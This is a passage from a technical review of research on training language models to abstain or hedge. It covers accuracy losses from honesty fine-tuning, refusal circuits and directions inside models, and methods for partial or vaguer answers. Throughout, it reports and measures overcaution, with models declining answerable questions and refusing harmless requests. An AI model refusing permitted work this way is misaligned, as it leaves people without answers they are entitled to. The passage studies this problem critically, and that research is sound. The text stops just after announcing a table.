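Adapters such as LoRA leave a model's original weights unchanged, unlike full fine-tuning. Ni and colleagues say they used adapters for EliCal because Yang and colleagues had shown that full fine-tuning for honesty can harm question answering.

The evidence for that is weak. Yang and colleagues did use full fine-tuning, and their Absolute method lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on TriviaQA by 2.4 points, but ordinary fine-tuning with no "I don't know" targets lowered it by 2.2 points. They also tested the Confidence method with verbal statements on other models. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 83.1% for Llama 2 70B and from 58.9% to 51.2% for Baichuan2 7B, but rose from 44.4% to 49.6% for Qwen 7B. Baichuan2 declined to answer 15.8% of the questions it had previously got right, or 9.3% of the test, enough to account for its whole loss.

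Yang and colleagues didn't train adapters for comparison, and their learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update) was one-twentieth of the rate Zhang and colleagues used for R-Tuning. Full fine-tuning with larger updates may do more damage. In Zhu and colleagues' CRaFT study, a control run without refusals lost almost 12 points on TriviaQA, which suggests that fine-tuning itself caused the loss, rather than abstention.

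The closest comparison between full fine-tuning and LoRA comes from the CRaFT and GRAIT papers' results for plain refusal tuning of Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. The fully fine-tuned model answered 59% of the questions and got 77% of those right, while the LoRA version answered 85% and got 67% right. LoRA preserved more right answers largely because the resulting model refused less often, though other settings may also have differed between the papers.

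Fine-tuning with adapters doesn't prevent losses either. Jha and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B using LoRA and an abstention reward of 0.3, and the share of medical exam questions it answered correctly fell from 67.5% to 48.0%. With a reward of −0.5, the model never abstained but answered only 60.6% correctly. About a third of the loss may therefore have been unrelated to abstention, although the test had only about 100 questions.

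Jha and colleagues' math results show much larger damage. Granite 3.3 2B originally got 49.6% of the problems right, and reinforcement learning alone, with an abstention reward of −0.25, raised that to 66.0%. When R-Tuning came first and the abstention reward was −0.95, the model got only 25.2% right, although it declined just 5.4% of the problems. Abstentions therefore explain at most 5.4 points of the 24.4-point fall from the original score, and worse answers explain at least 19. The model lost this ability even though training changed only a small set of added weights. Jha and colleagues think that too many "I don't know" responses in the R-Tuning stage did lasting harm.

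EliCal better protects the model's answers and general capabilities because its adapters produce only a confidence score. A developer can switch them off during answering so that the original model writes the answer.

### The hallucination tax

Ordinary reinforcement learning can have the opposite side effect, making models decline to answer too rarely. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition math problems, rewarding only right answers. The chat version of Qwen2.5 7B declined 30% of a set of unanswerable math word problems before training and 8% afterward. Declining never earned a reward, so training did nothing to preserve it.

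To restore the behavior, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini made these versions, for example by deleting a necessary fact or making a condition ambiguous. The model earned a reward only for saying "I don't know" on these problems and only for a right answer on solvable ones. Each cell below gives the result of ordinary reinforcement learning, then the result with the unanswerable problems mixed in.

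| Model | Unanswerable math declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Average accuracy on five solvable math tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% / 81% | 1% / 94% | 52.8% / 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat version | 8% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 53.4% / 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% / 4% | 16% / 35% | 49.4% / 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 0% / 79% | 1% / 70% | 33.8% / 31.8% |

Accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points on average. The three Qwen models lost the most, 7 to 10 points, on a contest with only 40 problems, so those figures are uncertain even though Shi and colleagues averaged eight runs.

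The accuracy scores don't show how much of this loss came from abstention. The new problems replaced solvable ones, so the models also had less practice solving problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's problems and judged about 87% of them properly unanswerable. If some of the rest were still solvable, training on them would have taught the models to decline problems they could solve. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 2.2 points while hardly learning to decline unanswerable math, which suggests that abstention doesn't explain the whole loss.

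Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more. At a 50% share, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and from about 36% to 25% for Llama, while the chat version of Qwen stayed at about 50% or more. The small math model declined most unanswerable questions only once the share reached 30%, so no single proportion is safe for all models.

Shi and colleagues used only unanswerable questions in their factual test, so a model that declined every factual question would score 100%. The results therefore don't adequately support their interpretation that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. The dataset they used, SelfAware, also has answerable questions, and testing those would have shown whether the models could tell the two kinds apart.

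### Controls needed to identify the cause

To attribute a drop in performance to abstention training, researchers need to compare the model with one that had the same training except for learning to abstain. They also need to count abstentions separately on every test, because benchmarks such as MMLU normally score "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Finally, they need the trained model's answers to the questions it declined. Right answers would show that the training changed only its willingness to answer, while wrong answers to questions it used to get right would point to lost ability.

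| Study | Same training without abstention | Abstentions counted separately | Answers to declined questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Collected, but left out of the accuracy figure |
| Yang and colleagues | For trivia and MMLU, not for helpfulness | For trivia and MMLU, not for helpfulness | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Not on solvable problems | No |
| Jha and colleagues | Only a reward setting that produced no abstentions | Yes | No |
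| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Che and colleagues' collapse experiment also meets all three requirements, but both studies that meet them tested small models on short factual questions. The tests of coding, instruction following and open-ended help each fail to meet at least one requirement. There is even less evidence on larger models, since Yang and colleagues tested their 70-billion-parameter model only on trivia, and the reasoning methods in *REIN* were tried on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

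## Studies of model internals

A model that declines a question it used to answer correctly may have lost the answer or may be withholding it. Che and colleagues' collapse experiment is an example of withholding, since the model still answered correctly when forced to answer. Studies of model internals look for the computation that causes this withholding.

Each layer of a language model turns its input into lists of numbers called activations. Probes can use these numbers to estimate confidence and to predict whether a model will abstain. A direction is a pattern of change in the activations that goes with some property. Researchers often find one by subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from the average for another. A circuit is a group of the model's parts that together produce a behavior.

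A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers change activations or switch off parts of the model, then check whether the output changes. A probe can also detect something other than what its label suggests. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), nearly all of Qwen3 1.7B's abstentions opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the abstention probe had detected that upcoming phrase.

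### The default-refusal circuit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a more readable model to imitate parts of it. The readable model uses 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They mapped how the active features affected one another, then tested the maps by changing features in Claude itself.

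When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologized and said it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features drove this reply. Features that are active in almost any chat with a user switch this group on, so declining seems to be the default. When Claude was asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude replied "Basketball".

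The interventions mostly supported this account. Boosting the known-answer features made Claude name a sport for Batkin, such as chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified". Claude's knowledge of Jordan was presumably intact, so weakening the signal that normally permits an answer caused Claude to over-abstain.

The circuit can therefore cause both false answers and unnecessary abstention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had activated some of the known-answer features, which suppressed the default of declining to answer. Claude could also abstain despite knowing a fact if the name in the question were too unfamiliar to suppress that default. Honesty fine-tuning could make this more common by strengthening the default, though Lindsey and colleagues didn't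 test that.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in a base model that mark names as known or unknown, and showed that the same directions affected refusals in the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to reuse a recognition signal that the base model already had. The directions also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt. A model may therefore fail to retrieve a fact stored in its weights when it classifies the name as unknown.

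This circuit is only part of the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues had to change features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects. Boosting the "unknown name" features didn't make Claude decline the Jordan question. They got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Removing the option to abstain

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested more directly whether models withhold answers. Three commercial models, including GPT-5.4-nano, judged whether conclusions in logic problems were true or false. When also offered "Unknown", the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems, although every problem had a definite answer. When the researchers repeated the problems marked "Unknown" without that option, the models got about 66% right.

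Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer but abstained anyway. However, guessing alone would get 50% right. If the models guessed whenever they couldn't answer, their 66% accuracy means they could answer only about a third of the questions (32%, plus half of the other 68% by guessing). Many of the abstentions may therefore have reflected real uncertainty.

The evidence from inside the models is also mixed. A classifier that read the written reasoning behind these abstentions found the correct verdict in 40.6% of cases and a wrong one in 37.4%, which is close to chance. In the open model Olmo 3 7B, adding the "Unknown" option raised the probability of that answer mainly in the later layers, and most of all in the version with supervised instruction tuning. This is consistent with the model overriding an answer late, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers contained the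 right answer. The increase was also almost the same on problems the model got wrong without the option.

### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score, from which they calculated a margin:

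Δ = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

A positive margin predicts an answer and a negative one an abstention, which matched the model's full reply 97.6% of the time. The margin is roughly a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and its MLP blocks, which process information at each word position. The researchers could therefore look for the parts that mattered most:

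1. They gave every part a dial that could run from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on).
2. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
3. They continued the training twice from that point, once with added pressure to turn all the dials up and once with pressure to turn them down.
4. Parts that stayed on despite the downward pressure counted as promoting answers, and parts that stayed off despite the upward pressure counted as promoting abstention.

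The resulting circuit contained a median of 5.2% of a model's parts. The parts that promote answers tended to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer. This helps explain why models answer questions that have no answer.

Amplifying the model's answer-promoting parts up to threefold reduced over-abstention, cutting the share of answerable questions declined from 32.0% to 21.0%, but raised the share of unanswerable questions answered from 29.6% to 41.8%. Amplifying the abstention-promoting parts had roughly the opposite effect. Both changes shift the model's threshold for answering without making it better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions.

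A small network that took each part's contribution as a separate input reduced both kinds of error. It declined only 12.7% of answerable questions, and its overall accuracy of 81.4% implies that it let through about 24.5% of unanswerable ones. The models' activations therefore contained information about answerability that the models didn't fully use when deciding whether to answer. The network had the advantage of training on labeled examples, though a linear classifier on the same inputs achieved most of the gain.

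This doesn't show that the models were withholding correct answers, because "answerable" again means only that an answer exists.

### Knowledge refusals and safety refusals

Son and colleagues expanded their matched prompts into 213 sets of four. The prompts in a set might ask for the phone number of a fictional person, a private person, the Library of Congress and a building's management office, with the last two serving as harmless versions. The team tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B as released and after further training in both kinds of refusal.

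Subtracting the average activations for the harmless prompts gave one direction for knowledge refusals and another for safety refusals. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A probe trained on the safety prompts also separated knowledge refusals from their harmless versions with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on the knowledge prompts reached only 58% to 63% on the safety prompts, where chance is 50%. The two kinds of refusal diverged most in the final layers. Son and colleagues infer that a model determines that it will refuse before it determines the reason.

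The overlap between knowledge and safety directions depends on the prompts. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* reports a similarity of only 0.19 between the most effective direction of each kind in Qwen3 4B. Its knowledge prompts were trivia questions and its safety prompts were instructions, so the two sets of prompts had less in common.

Interventions confirm that the overlap affects behavior. In both studies, adding a refusal direction made models decline more prompts they should have answered. Subtracting the safety direction made Qwen3 4B answer when it should have declined. The model had not recognized an invented film character, but after the change it named an actress who supposedly played her.

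Adding a direction to a model's activations can prevent errors, but it can also suppress correct answers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026), an intervention raised a Llama model's abstention rate by 40 percentage points on questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly, and by 33 points on questions it had answered correctly.

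Son and colleagues also found that the order of training matters. They used CRaFT for knowledge refusals and, for safety, the FalseReject dataset, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones that look harmful. The last column shows how many of those harmless requests the models refused.

| Model and training | MMLU | Grade-school math | TriviaQA, right / wrong | Harmless requests refused |
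|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 62.9% | 65.5% | 63.1% / 19.8% | 26.4% |
| Llama, knowledge only | 65.5% | 42.3% | 51.6% / 8.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama, knowledge then safety | 61.8% | 66.6% | 57.5% / 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Llama, safety then knowledge | 46.6% | 35.3% | 42.2% / 8.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, original | 69.0% | 62.6% | 45.3% / 30.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen, knowledge only | 70.8% | 37.5% | 43.8% / 11.0% | 54.8% |
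| Qwen, knowledge then safety | 70.5% | 70.1% | 44.8% / 11.6% | 18.2% |
| Qwen, safety then knowledge | 61.5% | 60.2% | 41.1% / 15.3% | 65.8% |
| Gemma, original | 71.2% | 47.6% | 68.2% / 19.6% | 82.8% |
| Gemma, knowledge only | 65.2% | 45.2% | 53.3% / 9.2% | 68.6% |
| Gemma, knowledge then safety | 69.6% | 51.8% | 67.5% / 8.8% | 32.4% |
| Gemma, safety then knowledge | 60.3% | 45.3% | 43.6% / 11.5% | 84.2% |

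Safety tuning followed by knowledge tuning lowered general scores and correct answers in all three models, while the reverse order mostly preserved them. The difference was large for Llama and Gemma but small for Qwen on TriviaQA.

The Gemma results are also evidence that models withhold answers. Knowledge tuning alone cut Gemma's rate of correct answers from 68.2% to 53.3%, and safety tuning afterward raised it to 67.5%. The safety examples are unlikely to have taught the model trivia, so most of the missing answers were probably still stored in the model after knowledge tuning.

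Son and colleagues suggest that safety tuning suppresses answers broadly when knowledge tuning follows it. Alternatively, FalseReject may correct excess caution, but only if it comes last. The shared direction doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because transfer between probes was about as lopsided in the original models as after tuning in either order. The MMLU and math scores also don't separate abstentions from wrong answers, so part of the apparent loss of capability may be abstentions.

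### Answer confidence and answerability

A model may abstain because its answer is probably wrong or because the question has no answer. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether one confidence score can detect both cases. Five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from SelfAware, half of which have no definite answer.

Confidence based on token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 64% to 84%. It barely separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of 54% to 67%. A probe on the activations scored 97% to 99% on that second task. For Gemma 2 2B, average confidence on a standardized scale was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for replies to unanswerable questions.

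These averages show how a single confidence threshold causes needless refusals. The model is about as confident on unanswerable questions as on those it gets wrong, and some of those replies score as high as right answers. Blocking nearly all of them requires a threshold so high that it also blocks many right answers. With a separate test for answerability, the threshold can be lower.

Wagner compared a single confidence threshold with two thresholds, each on a different signal, in Llama 3.1 8B. Both designs could answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and release at most 50% of wrong answers. The test contained only 16 right answers, of which the single threshold kept 5 (31%) and the two thresholds kept 12 (75%). A single score that combined both signals kept 13, so the benefit comes from using both signals rather than from having two cutoffs.

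The probe's near-perfect score also overstates what the activations reveal. A classifier given only the words of the SelfAware questions scored 87%, because the unanswerable ones are often philosophical. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption, the probe scored 69% to 73%, compared with 59% for the word-based classifier and 50% to 58% for confidence.

On the Reddit questions, Wagner also instructed Llama to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Llama objected to 74% of the questions with a false assumption but also to 57% of those without one, in one case denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. When Wagner gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe ranked most suspect, these rates fell to 42% and 14%. When the same number of questions was chosen at random, the rates were 26% and 20%.

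Honesty fine-tuning could create the same confusion between unanswerable and hard questions if it trains a model to answer "I don't know" to both. Ling and colleagues propose this as a cause of the needless abstentions in their logic problems. When they asked the models why they had abstained, the models gave the problem rather than their own ability as the reason at least 94.6% of the time, although every problem had an answer. Wagner's study can't confirm the idea because it includes no interventions or abstention training.

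### How far the findings extend to larger models

Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the activations. Some of it also holds for larger models. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their method on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters and improved accuracy by an average of 6.3 points on new question sets. In Wagner's models, confidence did not become a better indicator of unanswerable questions as size increased.

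Ling and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 and found that the tuned versions abstained more, but this difference largely disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters. Larger models can still decline many questions they know the answer to. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models first answered SimpleQA questions and could abstain in a second phase. GPT-4o declined 65% of the questions it had answered correctly and 85% of those it had answered incorrectly. For Qwen3 235B, the figures were 7% and 13%. These results describe only behavior, so they don't show whether the same circuits are responsible.

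These studies also leave a gap that larger models alone wouldn't fill. The circuit studies by Lindsey and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues examined ordinary chat models and did not compare models before and after honesty fine-tuning. Son and colleagues did train models to abstain, but their analysis excluded every over-abstention because they kept only prompt sets in which all six models refused the two problem requests and answered the two harmless ones.

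## Graded and partial answers

Most of the methods described so far have a model either answer in full or say "I don't know", but a model often knows part of an answer. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. It gave March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the year is right. A model trained to abstain would probably decline this question, so the user wouldn't get a false date but wouldn't learn the year either.

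| Option | Possible reply | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | "March 22, 1958" | A false date that looks certain |
| Stated confidence | "I'm 95% sure it was 1958, but only 5% sure it was March 22" | Both claims, with a warning about one |
| Less specific answer | "1958" or "the 1950s" | A true answer with less detail |
| Reliable parts only | "Mark Bils is a professor at the University of Rochester" (when asked for a short biography) | True facts, but no birth date |
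| Another attempt | The system rewords the question or rechecks its candidate answers | Perhaps the right date, December 1, 1958 |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | Nothing false and nothing useful |

### When a vaguer answer is worth giving

Chow's rule extends easily to answers of this kind. Suppose an exact right answer earns 1, an error −λ and an abstention 0, and a less specific right answer earns w, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the less specific answer has probability q of being right, it earns q(w + λ) − λ on average, so it beats abstaining when

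q > λ/(w + λ)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point and a correct full date earns 1, giving the full date is better than abstaining when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A year that earns half a point must be more than 67% likely to be right, because there is less to gain from it. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, these thresholds rise to 75% and 86%.

A model might have a 5% chance of getting Bils's full birth date right and a 95% chance of getting the year right. If a correct date scores 1, a correct year scores 0.5, and a wrong answer loses 1, then giving the date scores −0.9 on average and giving the year scores about 0.43. But for someone filling in a form that requires the full date, the year alone is worth almost nothing, so giving it is no better than saying "I don't know".

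### Answers at several levels of detail

Most question sets accept only one level of detail, so they give no credit for a correct but less specific answer, such as only the year. Yona and colleagues built GRANOLA-EQ, which accepts several levels. For each of 12,452 questions, they had a language model write less specific versions of the answer, using short descriptions from the Wikidata knowledge base. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the set accepts Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex or England. A reply counts as accurate if it matches any level. Its informativeness is exp(−k(i − 1)), where i is the matched level, starting from 1 for the most specific, and k sets how fast the credit falls.

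They also proposed a method called DRAG for producing such answers. The model answers several times, and a second prompt is used to find what the answers have in common. For Bils, that should give "1958". If the answers share nothing meaningful, the reply is "I don't know". The table shows approximate results for Google's PaLM 2-M, with the figures for exact answers calculated from the other three columns.

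| Method | Exact and right | Less specific and right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answering | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0% |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 39% | 5% | 36% | 20% |
| DRAG | 37% | 20% | 36% | 7% |

DRAG improves on the prompt by giving true but vaguer answers to many questions that the prompt would make the model decline. It doesn't recover the exact answers that the prompt loses.

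Some of those answers may be guesses. As Yona and colleagues acknowledge, a model could guess "Russia" as a birthplace from a Russian-sounding name. Coarse facts are the easiest to guess, which weakens their conclusion that models know such facts about rare subjects. They based it on DRAG's accuracy on this test, which held up even for obscure people and places. In a manual check, about 6% of accepted answers only repeated what the question implied, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer.

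### Backing off with a guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose the level of detail so that replies are right at a stated rate. They count a reply as right if a trusted reference implies it. For example, if the reference gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace as Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, the reply "Kentucky" is also right. Removing detail from a reply makes it compatible with more possible truths.

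The method needs a series of replies to each question, each weaker than the last, ending in one that claims nothing. For each question in a calibration set, it finds how much the reply must be weakened before it and all weaker replies are correct. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, it weakens the reply to every new question by the 90th smallest of those amounts. If the new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, at least 90% of replies will contain no false claim, on average over calibration sets.

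In the experiments, GPT-4 broke each reply into claims and the software deleted the least certain ones. The share of replies with no errors rose from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions and from 75% to 95% on math problems. Most of the claims remained. But a reply with no claims left counts as correct, so the guarantee doesn't limit over-abstention. The same is true of the guarantee for conformal abstention on whole answers.

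Deletion also can't help when an answer makes only one claim, as with the question about Bils, because nothing would be left. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, rewrite the claim instead. They sample 100 answers from Llama 3 8B, start with the most common one and add the most similar alternatives until the group covers a chosen share of the samples. For the date of Brexit, a group that starts with 2020 would add 2019 before 2016. GPT-4o then writes one statement that describes the group, and calibration questions determine how large the group must be.

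On both SimpleQA and Natural Questions, accuracy rose as the answers became vaguer, and it stayed within the guaranteed range. But some of the rewritten claims are too vague. A model trained on these rewrites changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994" at a medium confidence level. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is not a common birthdate, which is very likely true but useless.

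Jiang and colleagues also report that their small model reached higher accuracy on SimpleQA than GPT-4o. However, they changed the grading prompt to accept answers less specific than the reference, while the 38.2% they quote for GPT-4o is its published score for ordinary answers. GPT-4o could also have given less specific answers, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model knows more.

### Vaguer claims in long answers

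Only some of the claims in a long reply need weakening. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) have the model split its reply into single claims and state its confidence in each. For each claim below a confidence threshold, the model writes a series of increasingly vague versions, the last of which makes no claim, and rates its confidence in those too. The software picks the most specific version above the threshold, and the model combines the chosen claims into a new reply.

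To compare this with deletion, they needed to measure how much information a claim carries. They use the share of possible subjects that it rules out:

I = 1 − log(number of subjects the claim fits) ÷ log(number of subjects of that type)

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so replacing the city with the country keeps about 70% of the claim's information. Coverage is the information in the edited reply divided by the information in the original.

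Across five models, replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones instead of deleting them lowered the area under the risk–coverage curve by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on a broader set of questions. A simpler method, in which the model rewrites each doubtful claim once instead of producing a series of rewrites, came within about 8% of the full method on average. Putting the threshold in the prompt didn't produce a meaningful tradeoff. Models trained to abstain also barely respond to a threshold given this way.

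Goren and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 edited replies with the originals, unlabeled, and choose the more useful reply in each pair or call a tie. They ran the comparison three times. A person who labeled 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority of the runs on 25.

| Model that wrote the replies | Edited reply preferred | Tie | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four open-weight models | 55 | 16 | 9 |
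| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |

The open-weight models made many more mistakes, so editing had more to fix. In many of the pairs where the judges preferred GPT-5.2's original reply, they found both versions about equally correct, so editing had only removed detail. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but the results suggest that vagueness can make an accurate model less helpful overall, even when every vague claim is true. GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models, and the problem may be worse for more accurate ones.

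### Stating a confidence

A model can also keep the detail and say how sure it is. Yang and colleagues' Confidence method trains models to do this in short answers. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to whole paragraphs in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text make calibrated forecasts, meaning that the answers readers are 60% sure of are right 60% of the time.

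In the first stage of training, Llama 2 7B writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model merges them into a summary that reports how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band and 5% another, the summary gives roughly those percentages. Llama learns to write such summaries through supervised fine-tuning. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards text that helps a reader answer a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader, after seeing the text, assigns to the right answer.

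This reward is the log of the probability that the reader assigns to the right answer, with no separate category for abstention. Text that leaves the reader 60% sure of the right answer scores −0.51, and text that leaves the reader 20% sure scores −1.61. If "I don't know" leaves the reader guessing evenly among ten answers, it scores −2.30, so the model gains by sharing even weak evidence, as long as it states the odds honestly. In automated and human evaluations, the trained model was much better calibrated than models tuned for factuality and had similar accuracy. These results also held for scientific questions and biographies.

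Jiang and colleagues object that people may not know how to interpret a hedge. Words such as "likely" have no fixed probability, and "I think there is an 80% chance" may describe the model's subjective certainty rather than how often it is right. They didn't test this on users. Band and colleagues' definition answers part of the objection because it is based on a hedge's effect on the reader, but their result depends on readers taking the stated odds into account.

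### Uncertainty-aware instruction tuning

Instead of hedging each claim as it comes, a model can list its doubts at the end. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, call their version UNIT. They had first tried removing unfamiliar claims from the training replies of Llama 3.1 8B, which made the model more truthful but less helpful. UNIT leaves the replies alone and adds to them:

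1. GPT-4o splits each training reply into single claims.
2. An uncertainty score, calculated from the model's token probabilities, ranks the claims.
3. The most uncertain quarter go into a "reflection" section after the reply.
4. Fine-tuning trains the model on the reply and the reflection together.

Across nine mixtures of training data and two tests, the main part of each reply showed no statistically significant difference in helpfulness or truthfulness from replies after ordinary fine-tuning. Truthfulness did drop a lot in one of the 18 comparisons, from 77% to 68%, with a dataset in which only 171 examples had a reflection.

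The warnings are only slightly better than chance at separating false claims from true ones. Wu and colleagues average the share of false claims that the model flags and the share of true claims that it leaves unflagged, so flagging at random scores 50%. The trained models scored between 50.5% and 54.7%. A model could score 54% by flagging 30% of its false claims and 22% of its true ones. The models had mostly learned to reproduce the uncertainty score, but that score predicts errors poorly. Flagging claims by the best possible cutoff on it would have reached only about 62% on the same measure. A reader who checked every flagged claim would do a lot of work to find a few errors, and most of the false claims would have no warning.

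### HALT

*High Accuracy, Less Talk* trains a model to give only the parts of an answer that it can get right. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) covers biographies, competition math, medical questions and code, and the trained model needs no extra sampling or software in use. The training data comes from the model's own attempts:

1. The pretrained model sees four worked examples and then answers each training question five times.
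2. Software or another model splits each reply into fragments. These are single facts in a biography, steps in a math solution, sentences in a medical explanation and lines in a program.
3. Llama 3 405B checks the fragments against a reference answer or the person's Wikipedia article. It judges each fact in a biography separately. In the other three subjects, later fragments build on earlier ones, so it finds the first mistake and everything after that counts as wrong.
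4. A setting called α picks one of the five replies. False facts in a biography are deleted, and in the other subjects the words "Unsure from here" replace everything from the first mistake onward.
5. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the results.

The model produced every remaining fragment itself, so the training doesn't teach it to state facts it never learned. In a manual check, however, the evaluator mislabeled on average about 0.3 of 9.6 facts per biography and 1.1 of 7.9 lines per program.

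The setting α controls the trade-off between completeness and correctness. The method ranks the five replies from least to most accurate, and α determines how far up the ranking it picks one. A low α selects a poor reply, which gives a low estimate of what the model can do. In one training question, the task is to find what fraction of a rectangle a triangle with the same base and height takes up. At α = 40%, the target response stops after the triangle's area. At 60%, it continues to the rectangle's area, and at 80% it reaches the answer, one half. Like the all-ten labeling rule, a low α trains the model to stop before steps that it often gets right.

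The most cautious version was Llama 3 70B trained on all four subjects at α = 40%. Its correctness, the share of given fragments that are right, was 87%, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning. Its completeness, the number of right fragments as a share of those a full answer needs, was 25%, about half that of standard fine-tuning.

As a rough estimate from these averages, when a full answer needs ten fragments, the standard model gives about 4.7 right and 4.5 wrong ones, and the HALT model gives 2.5 right and 0.4 wrong. HALT training removes about two wrong fragments for each right one it loses, which is worthwhile if a wrong fragment does more than half as much harm as a right one does good.

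The paper combines the two measures in an F1 score, their harmonic mean. The table shows F1 scores for separate Llama 3 70B models trained on each subject. Whole-answer abstention is Cheng and colleagues' method. Random trimming cuts fragments from the end of each reply until the average length matches HALT's.

| Method | Biographies | Math | Medical questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
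| Whole-answer abstention | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Random trimming | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| HALT | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

Partial answers clearly beat whole-answer abstention on math and code, where a model that declines the whole problem discards every correct step. HALT clearly outscores standard fine-tuning only on biographies. Random trimming does almost as well as HALT in the other three subjects, so HALT's choice of where to stop adds little to this score. Calculated from the averages, the very cautious model would score about 0.39, compared with about 0.49 for the standard model.

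F1 also gives credit for correct steps that don't reach an answer. A math solution that stops early can be 100% correct and still not help someone who needs the answer. A language model compared replies from the 70B HALT model at α = 60% with the base model's. When it picked a winner, it picked HALT 66% of the time for biographies but only 42% to 45% of the time for the other subjects.

A variant of HALT avoids much of this loss by marking doubtful fragments as uncertain instead of removing them. On math, medical questions and code, hiding the marked fragments raised correctness about as much as ordinary HALT did. Showing them kept replies about as complete as those from standard fine-tuning, and users can decide whether to read the doubtful parts.

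### Why long answers shrink

Reinforcement learning can shorten long answers even when nobody asks for shorter ones. In a study of short and long answers, Wang and colleagues gave long answers a reward of 1 only if every claim was right, and subtracted up to 0.2 if the reply contained little information.

That penalty may be too small. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, a bare one-claim reply scores 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 on average. A detailed ten-claim reply is entirely right only 60% of the time, so it scores 0.60. The detailed reply scores higher only if each claim has at least about a 98% chance of being right.

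Replies did get shorter. The table shows results for Qwen3 4B, with the last two columns worked out from the published averages.

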